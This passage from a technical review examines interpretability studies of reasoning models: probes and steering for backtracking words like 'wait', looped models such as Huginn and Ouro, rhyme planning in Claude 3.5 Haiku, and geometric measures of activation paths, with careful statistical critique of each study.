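
Troitskii and colleagues averaged these contributions over 620 traces cut just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it. None of the promoting features belonged only to the base model. More suppressing than promoting features belonged only to the reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning training also teaches a model when to carry on. The team warns that the crosscoder sorts features between models imperfectly.

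The researchers steered with all 100 features on a single prompt, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Strong steering with the promoting features often produced only strings of "wait". The suppressing features had more varied effects. Some made the model return to its initial approach, and others made it recall irrelevant things, including the apparently invented "Goldlerian Numbers", or repeat that it didn't know. Adding one feature made the model conclude, and subtracting it made the model look for another solution.

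The team also tested four features on 100 competition problems from MATH500, chosen because the model's trace had contained "wait". Without steering, the model solved 81. With steering over the first 100 tokens, it solved 84, 81 and 79 using three suppressing features, and 61 using a promoting feature. The standard error on 100 problems is about 4 points, so only the drop to 61 clearly differs from the baseline.

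That drop is weak evidence that extra turning back does harm. The added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation, which is far from anything the model would normally compute. The test also did not include a random vector of the same length. All four features lengthened solutions, by a median of 21% to 45%, including the three that had appeared to suppress "wait". The team selected the features at the last token before "wait", so the attribution scores don't show how far ahead these features could predict a turn.

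### A proposed circuit

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced the computation through the layers at that same last token. They applied the logit lens to 535 occurrences of "Wait" from a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 1,553 from a small Qwen3 model, all on grade-school math problems.

In the 28-layer distilled model, layers 8 to 15 contained a direction that distinguished requests for detailed reasoning from requests for concise reasoning. In layers 16 to 21, the most likely words were connectives such as "but" and "so". The probability of "Wait" rose sharply only in the last six layers. Adding "Be concise" to the prompt shifted the activations along the early direction, made words such as "so" more likely relative to "but", and lowered the probability of "Wait". Steering along the early direction had similar effects.

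These stages all occur while the model computes a single token. A decision can therefore appear in an earlier layer than the word without helping to predict the turn a sentence ahead. The layer readings also cover only positions where the model chose "Wait", so they don't show how often "but" ranks highest in the middle layers and the model then continues without turning back.

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a four-part circuit. A sensor and an evaluator, which tracks whether the reasoning is on a correct path, feed into a gate that combines their signals. An output stage then produces a word such as "Wait". According to the abstract, the decision to turn back comes before that word. The paper maps the full circuit in one model and finds that the base model has every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning added. How the gate combines the two signals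 depends on the subject, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every subject tested.

This would explain why the base model in Ward and colleagues' experiments had the signal but never acted on it. However, their reasoning model was trained on R1's traces, not through reinforcement learning of its own, so if the base model lacked a gate, a model can also learn one by imitation.

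The abstract calls the gate diffuse because high-rank interventions recover it but low-rank steering does not. The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions it changes, so adding one steering vector is a rank-one edit. If 200 directions contributed equally to a decision, removing one would reduce the signal by only 0.5%.

A single vector might make a model write "Wait" because strong steering along it reaches the output stage without reproducing what the gate normally does. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' results on the distilled model, where steering along the confidence direction strongly affected turning back, but readings along it did not predict when the model would stop.

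*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for actions. A nonlinear probe predicted how settled an agent's next action was from activations at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured value, versus 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But copying a few directions of these activations from one run into another never produced the intended action. Copying the full activations changed the action in 25% of pairs and produced the intended action in 21%.

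### Predicting the start of a turn

A probe that combines many weak signals may predict better than any one direction used for steering. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, another workshop paper from 2026, trained linear probes to predict whether backtracking would begin in the next step. Backtracking occurred in 3% to 10% of the chunks of the reasoning traces and tended to cluster. Predictions from surface features of the text reached an AUROC of up to 0.80, and the probes did better. They detected up to 47% of the cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

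This is more direct evidence of prediction than any of the steering results, because the probe predicts backtracking a step ahead and does better than a simple predictor based on surface features of the text. But if backtracking began in 50 of 1,000 steps, the probe would correctly flag about 24 of them and raise about 48 false alarms. A strong language model reading the same text might also do better than the surface features.

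### Does turning back do useful work?

*Backtracking is Decorative* also reports that removing the internal signal made models turn back about half as often without changing their accuracy. This held in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning. The paper concludes that turning back is not how reinforcement learning makes models more accurate.

Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expected change is small. *First Try Matters* compared the first answer with the final one in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Losing half of that gain would lower accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed in a test of 1,000 questions, where the standard error is 1.3 points at 80% accuracy.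 This estimate leaves out turns before the first answer, which could matter more. Accuracy could also stay the same because the turns that remain after the intervention include most of the useful ones.

A model may also correct an error without writing the correction down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* looked for the internal signal behind these silent recoveries from planted errors. The researchers took the average activation over the final answer in runs that had recovered and subtracted the average for ordinary runs on the same questions. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, this "critique vector" promoted "Wait" more than any other word, even though the model had never corrected the error in its written reasoning. Adding the vector made the model better at detecting mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse.

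If such a signal stays active when the model writes "Wait" less often, the model could keep its accuracy because it still corrects its errors. However, tests with planted errors may overstate how often models correct themselves. In ordinary traces, the models gave a right final answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases.

Hwang and colleagues did reduce accuracy by blocking the words themselves. Blocking words associated with wrong answers lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, slightly more than it had lowered the R1 distillation's. Blocking five words associated with right answers, such as "Therefore", lowered QwQ's accuracy by 1.5 points and the distillation's by 0.8. The experiment shows that these words matter to the models' reasoning. But the words associated with wrong answers included "In" and "If", and QwQ's list did not contain "Wait", so it can't isolate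 the effect of turning back.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* provides clearer evidence of real revision, defining a turn as a lasting change of answer. Runs with such a turn were 34% more accurate than runs without one. In 72% of turns, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. This suggests that it was moving away from a superficial match. But only 52% of turns ended on the right answer, and the accuracy comparison is between different questions, so it doesn't prove that revising caused the higher accuracy.

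*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model takes over for a few tokens whenever a gate triggers it. Planning words made up 1.9% of the classified tokens in the base model's own solutions but 33.3% of those in the takeovers. In many takeovers, the reasoning model briefly stopped to check something before the base model continued. In one example, the base model had lost track of which quantity an ambiguous clause referred to, and the check cleared this up. The reasoning model supplied the content of the check as well as the pause, so the benefit may not come from the pause itself.

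Much of what reinforcement learning adds also seems to come from a few token choices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced a base model's token wherever the version trained with reinforcement learning preferred a different one. Replacing 1% to 4% of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. This result fits either side of the dispute, since a replacement token could start a useful turn or set the model on a better method from the outset.

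Turning back may also help during training, even if it adds little when the model is used. In a second experiment, *First Try Matters* cut successful traces after the first through sixth answer proposals and trained two ordinary models on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens. The models trained on traces with six proposals were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on traces with one, even though their training data covered about half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. *First Try Matters* suggests that the longer traces teach several ways to solve a problem.

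### When going back is worth the cost

Even a turn that corrects a mistake takes tokens that the model could have used for a fresh attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking with making fresh attempts on the games CountDown and Sudoku, using small models they trained from scratch.

In CountDown, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. With 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 40, a player might try 8 + 6 = 14, 14 + 4 = 18 and 18 × 2 = 36, then go back and find 8 × 4 = 32, 6 + 2 = 8 and 32 + 8 = 40. One model learned from full records of such searches, including the dead ends. The other learned only from the correct paths and made many independent attempts at each test problem. The researchers gave both models the same amount of computation and tested them on 200 new problems.

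The model that turned back did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to search depth, because a hard Sudoku board has about 60 empty cells and a CountDown game takes only three operations. The training examples also differed in quality. The search program that generated them solved 98% of the Sudoku boards but only 57% of the CountDown games, and the CountDown model learned the program's inefficient search order. Making the CountDown model larger did not help.

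Writing out every step also hurt performance. When the team removed one intermediate step from the CountDown traces, the model learned to do that step internally and performed about as well as the model that made independent attempts.

Reinforcement learning changed the comparison. The CountDown model that turned back now solved nearly 70% of the problems, more than the search program that had taught it, and its search followed the program's less closely. The other model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that making many of them helped much less. In this setting, training improved accuracy through search with turning back, whereas *Backtracking is Decorative* denies that this happens in larger reasoning models. However, the CountDown model had only 17 million parameters and had learned no other way of solving the game.

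The comparison also favours independent attempts by counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This is reasonable for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, but the advantage of making 20 attempts would shrink on problems where it is hard to tell which answer is right.

Whether going back helps also varies between models on the same task. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. Some weaker models gained 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, while two of the stronger ones lost 1.8 and 5.8. The weaker models undid moves often, while the stronger ones rarely did. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the stronger models, finished more puzzles when it could undo moves but solved fewer correctly.

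### Average benefit and change of belief

The two sides of the dispute partly measure different things. *Backtracking is Decorative* measures the average effect on accuracy, whereas the studies of revision ask whether the model's preferred answer changed in a particular trace. If we compare the answers before and after turning back, the two are related by

change in accuracy = P(wrong → right) − P(right → wrong)

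Suppose turning back corrects a wrong answer in 5% of traces and makes a right answer wrong in another 5%. The average effect on accuracy is zero, but the answer changes in 10% of traces. Turning back can also affect the reasoning without changing the answer. For example, a check might raise the model's probability for its current answer from 60% to 95%. A count of changed answers would not include this effect.

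In the steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the models recovered from fewer wrong proposals, but overall accuracy barely changed, so the effect would not show in the average alone.

The belief shifts Boppana and colleagues measured are closer to the second question, though on hard questions these shifts did not consistently accompany reconsideration. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi decided when to cut reasoning short by distinguishing early, isolated repairs from severe backtracking late in a trace. At shallow and intermediate depths, their rule worked better than a fixed length limit, even though it used only the text written so far. Averaging over both kinds of turn would hide the difference this rule relies on.

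A more informative experiment would resample each trace repeatedly from just before a suspected turn, with the internal signal intact and with it removed, and compare the two distributions of outcomes. If they differed by more than sampling noise, the signal affected the outcome in that trace, whether or not accuracy changed over the whole benchmark. Repeating this for many traces would also provide better labels for a probe, which could learn to predict the turns that change the likely outcome instead of every "Wait".

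## Tasks and models in which the internal search can be observed

When a model reasons in ordinary prose, researchers have no independent record of what it should be computing at a given moment, so they can't check whether a probe's reading is correct. Some therefore use tasks where they know the correct search, such as finding a path through a small tree. Others study models that reason in vectors instead of words, because they can convert the model's internal state into an answer at every step. Rhyming verse is also useful because the rhyme limits how a line can end before the model writes it.

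### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then the goal (a node at the tip of a branch), then the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

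In a smaller tree with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, E→F and E→G, the root is A and the goal is G, so the model has to choose between B and C before it writes anything. The model works upwards from the goal, which leaves no choices to make because every node has only one parent. A search from the root might try C, reach a dead end and go back.

| Layer | Operation | Path held where the model will write |
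|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each edge's start alongside its end, for all edges at once, and copies the goal | G |
| 2 | Looks up the edge that ends in G | E→G |
| 3 | Looks up the edge that ends in E | B→E→G |
| 4 | Looks up the edge that ends in B | A→B→E→G |

The path has now reached A, so the next node is B. The first layer only prepares the edges and each later layer climbs one, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way, which is five here.

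For more distant goals, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting partial paths at tokens whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. If the main climb has reached node P and a comma holds the path M→N→P, the last layers can join the two, extending the main path by two edges at once. As a fallback, the model favours children of the current node that are not leaf nodes.

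Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activations between trees. If the head in layer 3 really looks up the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They measured how much of the model's performance survived such swaps:

share recovered = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a prediction error, and L_random is the error of a model that treats all tokens as equally likely. For example, if the error were 0.24 after the swap, 2.9 for the random model and 0.1 for the intact model, the share would be 95%. The measured share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. Replacing the pieces stored at commas and similar tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, but had a significant effect on paths longer than five.

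The evidence for this account is unusually strong because the account predicts which swaps will be harmless and at what distance the stored pieces will start to matter. However, the model never turns back, so the study can't show what happens inside a model that does.

### Watching the leading answer change

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, first encodes the prompt as e, then repeats a block R of four layers, and finally converts the result into token probabilities with its output layers C:

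hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁, e)

pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

The model's developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so the output layers can turn any hᵢ into a prediction pᵢ. This is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at step i, and obtaining it requires no trained probe.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* applies this to 260 four-option questions, with 30 steps per question and 25 orders of the options. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Such lasting changes of answer occurred in 32% of runs.

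The paper doesn't specify whether the 34% accuracy advantage of these runs is in percentage points or relative, but a relative advantage fits the other figures better. The answer after a turn is by definition the final one, and it was right in 52% of turns. If the advantage were 34 points, the other runs would have been right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative advantage would put them at 0.52 / 1.34, or 39%.

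The two groups of runs may involve different questions, so comparing the abandoned answer with the final one in the same run would be better. The paper's breakdown of abandoned answers allows a rough comparison of this kind. The most similar wrong option accounts for 72%, the next for 22% and the least similar for 6%. These add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a right answer, or the breakdown leaves out the cases where it did. If it never did, turning back added about 0.32 × 0.52, or 17 percentage points, to overall accuracy. If the breakdown is incomplete, the net gain could be much smaller. The researchers did not block the revisions to see whether accuracy fell.

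The breakdown also affects the comparison with chance. A random choice among three wrong options would pick the most similar one 33% of the time, not 25% as the paper states. The observed 72% is still far higher, but this may only be because the model usually favors the most similar wrong option at first. In that case, most turns would be away from that option, whatever caused them.

The evidence that difficulty affects the search is stronger, because the researchers changed only the wrong options. Huginn took 54% more steps to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated. The abstract reports that unrelated options shorten this phase by 54%, but the reduction is actually 35%, because the 54% is measured relative to the shorter phase.

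### Is this search typical of looped models?

Other experiments on Huginn found less sign of step-by-step reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If the model did the multiplication first, the intermediate result 6 should become likely before the answer 7. In 67 sums that it solved, both numbers became more likely during the early steps, but the final answer was the likelier of the two. Around the sixth step, the intermediate result became likelier in most examples. The model may have been rechecking its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

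They also found that extra repetitions improved accuracy much less than written reasoning did. On grade-school mathematics problems, going from 4 to 32 repetitions raised Huginn's accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, while letting it reason in text raised accuracy to 24.9% under the stricter of two scoring rules.

Huginn also seems to retain little information from its earlier steps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, replaced the encoded prompt e with the encoding of a different prompt partway through the repetitions. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at step 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two steps. A model that keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt like this can keep little lasting record of the options it has rejected, so "search" may be too strong a word for what it does.

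Wang and Reid found a similar shift in Ouro, another looped model, on one riddle asking for the currency of the boot-shaped country before 2002. The tempting answer "euro" was readable at 259 places in the network during the second loop but later at only 188. Meanwhile, "Italy", which the model needs to work out the right answer, rose from 177 places to 390, and Ouro correctly answered "lira".

Such changes are probably uncommon in most looped models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compares eight of them. In six, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the model's answer were already final after the first loop. In Huginn, the slowest to settle, only 33% were, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Huginn also shows the clearest turning back. Many answer tokens are routine words, so these averages could hide occasional reversals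 at important ones.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

A probe might predict that an answer will be wrong without identifying the answer or the step where the reasoning fails. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this on a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters. The model runs its 48 layers four times per token and also reasons in text. For each question, it must decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown, so a program can determine the correct answer.

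An earlier version of the test cut each trace at the line marked as the final answer, but 56% of the traces had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe could easily appear to predict a conclusion that was already in the text. Kirin therefore switched to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and used only traces in which a detector found no stated answer.

A linear probe on the activations over the prompt and those 48 tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. The model gets hard questions wrong more often, so a probe could do well by recognising them. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that combined those probabilities with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Combining the baseline with the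 activations gave 0.734. The 95% interval for this improvement of 0.053 over the baseline was −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be due to chance.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong trace stated its answer first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well on the 73 pairs, at 72%.

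These experiments therefore don't show that the activations contain information missing from the text. The result for pairs also remains unconfirmed in other settings. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics and in 57% with another version of Ouro, and both intervals included chance.

In a separate experiment, Kirin tested how well a probe could read answer quality in each loop. The probe, at layer 8, picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Similar probes also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the signal can be read without looping. Kirin also tried steering the model along directions taken from probes and giving extra loops to questions that a probe marked as hard, but neither improved the answers.

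### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have identified a branch in a production model as it composed verse, and switched it before the model wrote the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

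The researchers traced the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the line break before the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" partway through that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Steering towards a different ending worked only at the line-break token.

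In a test on 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced a line about a green meadow. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injection can force an ending that the model probably would not have considered. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence of a real branch, because both words fit the rhyme and both were already active.

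The 70% measures how often an intervention controlled the ending, not how often someone could have predicted it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Even when two candidates are visible at the line break, one would still need to resample to check the odds of each.

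Smaller and open models plan less, or plan differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words before that word so that they lead up to it. Qwen-3 14B does this over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it writes "an" because features for "accountant" are already active. In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

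Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a signal for the coming rhyme can be easy to read from a model's activations without affecting the rhyme it writes. In the largest models of three families, linear probes could read the rhyme at the line break. When the researchers replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in 63% of runs at the best layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, although a probe could still forecast their rhymes from the line break.

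In two still smaller models, the choice of rhyme seems to come at the last moment. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) could redirect the rhyme by injecting a feature at the token just before the rhyming word, and in later experiments the line break had no influence. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also tested one of the two models, Gemma 2 2B, on the carrot line. The model ended its line with "habit" but showed no sign of having planned the word.

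### What carries over to reasoning in text

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. A rhyme makes early prediction easier because it narrows the possible endings in advance. Most sentences in a chain of thought have no comparable constraint, so the rhyme results don't imply that a probe could predict a turn in the reasoning a sentence ahead.

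Huginn's turns should also be easier to predict than turns in text. The model starts from a random internal state but then samples nothing between steps, so each state fully determines the ones that follow. A good enough probe could in principle predict a change of answer several steps ahead with certainty, which is impossible in a written trace because each token is drawn at random.

The events also differ, because a turn in Huginn is by definition a change of answer, whereas most of the written traces that Cheng and colleagues studied proposed only one answer. Huginn's internal organisation is also unusual. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each of Ouro's loops moves information between tokens in much the same pattern as a whole ordinary model of the Llama family, but Huginn's pattern matched none of the ordinary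 models that they knew of.

The depth limit from the tree experiment is more likely to apply to large models, although they have many more layers and may not use the same method. Any model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes the next token. Writing an intermediate result lets it start again from the first layer with that result available. If a problem needs more steps than fit into one pass, the activations early in a trace can't contain the worked-out answer, although they may contain a good guess. This may be partly why probes could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to graduate-level science questions only gradually.

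## Measuring the shape of the whole internal path

If an answer forms gradually over a trace, how the activations change along the trace may reveal more than a single activation. Several teams therefore treat the activations of successive tokens or steps as points on a path, and measure the path's length, directness, curvature and spread. They mostly use these measurements to predict whether the model will succeed. The main difficulty is that a longer response changes almost all of the measurements, even if the model reasons in the same way.

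### How to measure a path

Let h₀, h₁, …, h_T be activations from one layer, recorded at regular intervals through a response. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, divide the path's net displacement Δ, the straight-line distance from start to end, by its length L. They call the ratio directness:

L = Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

Δ = ‖h_T − h₀‖

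D = Δ / L

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that ends where it began has a directness of 0. They measure bending by the Menger curvature of three successive points A, B and C:

κ = 4 × area(ABC) / (|AB| × |BC| × |AC|)

This is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the three points. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, use the word curvature for something else, the cosine of the angle between two successive steps:

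c = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖), with vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

The cosine is 1 when the path goes straight on, 0 when it turns at a right angle and −1 when it reverses.

A path through (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3) has steps of length 4 and 3, so L is 7. Its displacement is 5, which gives a directness of 5/7, or 0.71. The cosine between the steps is 0. The three points form a triangle with an area of 6, so the Menger curvature is 24 / (4 × 3 × 5) = 0.4. Visiting the same points in the order (0, 0), (4, 3), (4, 0) gives a length of 8, a displacement of 4 and a directness of 0.5. The cosine drops to −0.6, a partial reversal, but the Menger curvature is still 0.4 because the triangle is the same. Results for one kind of curvature therefore don't carry over to the other.

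The cosine between successive steps can be negative even when the reasoning hasn't changed direction. If the activations are independent random points around a fixed centre, at an average squared distance of σ² from it, each step between them has an average squared length of 2σ². Two successive steps share a middle point, which is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so their dot product averages −σ². The cosine is therefore about −0.5, even though the path has no overall direction.

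Spread also has two common measures. One is variance, which Liang and colleagues compute over the activations so far, fitting a line to see how fast it grows. The other is the effective dimension, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that together account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%.

### Longer paths look less direct

If a path takes n steps of equal size s in unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, its length is ns but its displacement is only about s√n. Its directness is therefore about 1/√n, which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. If the activations instead keep moving within a fixed region, displacement stops growing and directness falls roughly as 1/n. Harder problems usually lead to longer responses, so their paths look less direct even when the model handles them the same way.

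Gjølbye and colleagues tested how much of the pattern remains after a correction for length. They paired six reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same families and gave them 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. They estimated each problem's difficulty b from the results of 32 models, using

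P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where θ is a model's ability. For each model and layer, they then fitted directness to the number of tokens N:

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

The remainder ε is the part of directness that length does not explain. If ε correlates positively with difficulty, paths on harder problems are more direct than expected for their length.

| Problems | Reasoning models, median correlation | Chat models, median correlation |
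|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Without the correction, the figure for reasoning models on programming was −0.73, which would have led to the opposite conclusion. The two kinds of model differ clearly only on programming.

Even that result depends on how one corrects for length. Using 1/√N instead of log N ranks the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation with the log N ranking drops to −0.003 when both directness and length are on logarithmic scales, and to −0.62 when responses of similar length are compared. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and chat models persists under all four corrections, though its size varies. They regard the variability of Menger curvature as the steadier measure. For reasoning models on programming, however, its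 median correlation with difficulty ranges from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the value closest to zero apparently comes from comparing responses of similar length. That comparison assumes the least about how length affects the path, so the near-zero result is a serious weakness.

The main correction, a straight line in log N, may also fit badly. If directness falls as a power of N, as in both examples above, the line leaves positive residuals for the shortest and longest responses. These could create or hide a relation between directness and difficulty.

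The corrected pattern at least does not just reflect difficulty that a linear probe could detect. When the researchers removed the directions such a probe could use in a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the correlation on programming problems barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

### Success predicted from the first fifth of a response

In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the start of a path can predict if the answer will be right. They used 86 competition mathematics problems, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest. Three Qwen2.5 chat models answered each question three times. From the first 20% of each response, the team computed seven features of the path: its average position, the spread of positions, the first and last activations, the average step, the average step size and the variation in step size. A logistic-regression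 classifier then used these features to predict whether the final answer would be correct, on questions it had not seen in training.

The AUROC was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the whole response, it was 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90, so most of the signal is present early.

Finding where the first 20% of a response ends requires knowing the response's full length, so the size of that window reveals the length. Masoomi and colleagues therefore also used the first 64 tokens of every response. The AUROC was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 with this fixed window, so the result does not depend on the length information.

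Difficulty is a bigger problem. A rule that predicts success on every easy question and failure on every hard one needs no activations at all, and its AUROC follows from the published success rates. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 186 correct responses, 124 of them to easy questions, and 72 wrong ones, 5 of them to easy questions. The rule's AUROC is

½ (1 + 124/186 − 5/72) = 0.80

| Model | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | AUROC of the easy/hard rule | AUROC of the path features |
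|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64% | 12% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 billion | 85% | 17% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 48% | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Over the first 20% of a response, the effective dimension distinguished easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95. The path features could therefore score well just by separating hard questions from easy ones. They did worse than the rule for the middle model. They did better for the other two, but they could have done so by picking up differences in difficulty within each group. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as in Kirin's tests on Ouro, would show whether the features detect more than difficulty, but for most questions here, the three answers were all right or all wrong.

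Response length could also account for some of the link between effective dimension and difficulty. A path of m points can vary in at most m − 1 directions, so a longer response can have a higher dimension. The team excluded responses that hit the token limit, but this doesn't equalise the lengths of the rest. Gjølbye and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity, with a threshold of 90% of the variance. On programming problems, correcting for length reduced its correlation with difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 for reasoning models, and from +0.24 to −0.03 for chat models.

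### Errors between layers and between steps

A path can also run through the layers of the network instead of along the text. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses such paths to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers fed Llama-3.1-8B each question together with one of the options, and recorded the change from layer to layer:

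dₜ,ℓ = hₜ,ℓ₊₁ − hₜ,ℓ

Subtracting neighbouring layers removes whatever they share. This removes much of the information about the wording, which a probe could exploit, but it also removes the path's location. The researchers therefore added back some of the location in two forms. One is the region, given by the nearest of 128 learned reference points. The other is the direction in which the activation vector points at each of six layers, regardless of its size.

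They trained the detector on one benchmark at a time and tested it on eight. On average it chose the right option 73.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a detector that used only the changes between layers and 59.5% for a linear probe on one layer. These averages include the training benchmark whenever it was among the eight. On unseen benchmarks alone, the averages were about 71.8%, 62.9% and 57.2%.

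Question difficulty can't explain this result, because the comparison is between answer options for the same question. The researchers also checked whether the wording alone could give away the right answer. They excluded two popular benchmarks, TriviaQA and HaluEval, because always choosing the shorter answer was right 88.8% and 95.9% of the time.

However, location contributes more than movement. In a version that scored the three signals separately, the direction alone was right on 73.2% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, compared with 59.4% for movement alone and 75.1% for all three together. But movement was the best single signal on a fact-checking benchmark, at 60.3%. The model also didn't write any of the answers, so the study can't show whether these signals would reveal an error in a trace still in progress.

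In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked for errors within written solutions. They averaged the activations over each step and measured the path's position, speed, acceleration and changes of direction. Their "teacher" detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error. But even at test time, the teacher needs labels showing which steps are correct, because it measures every step relative to the average of the correct steps.

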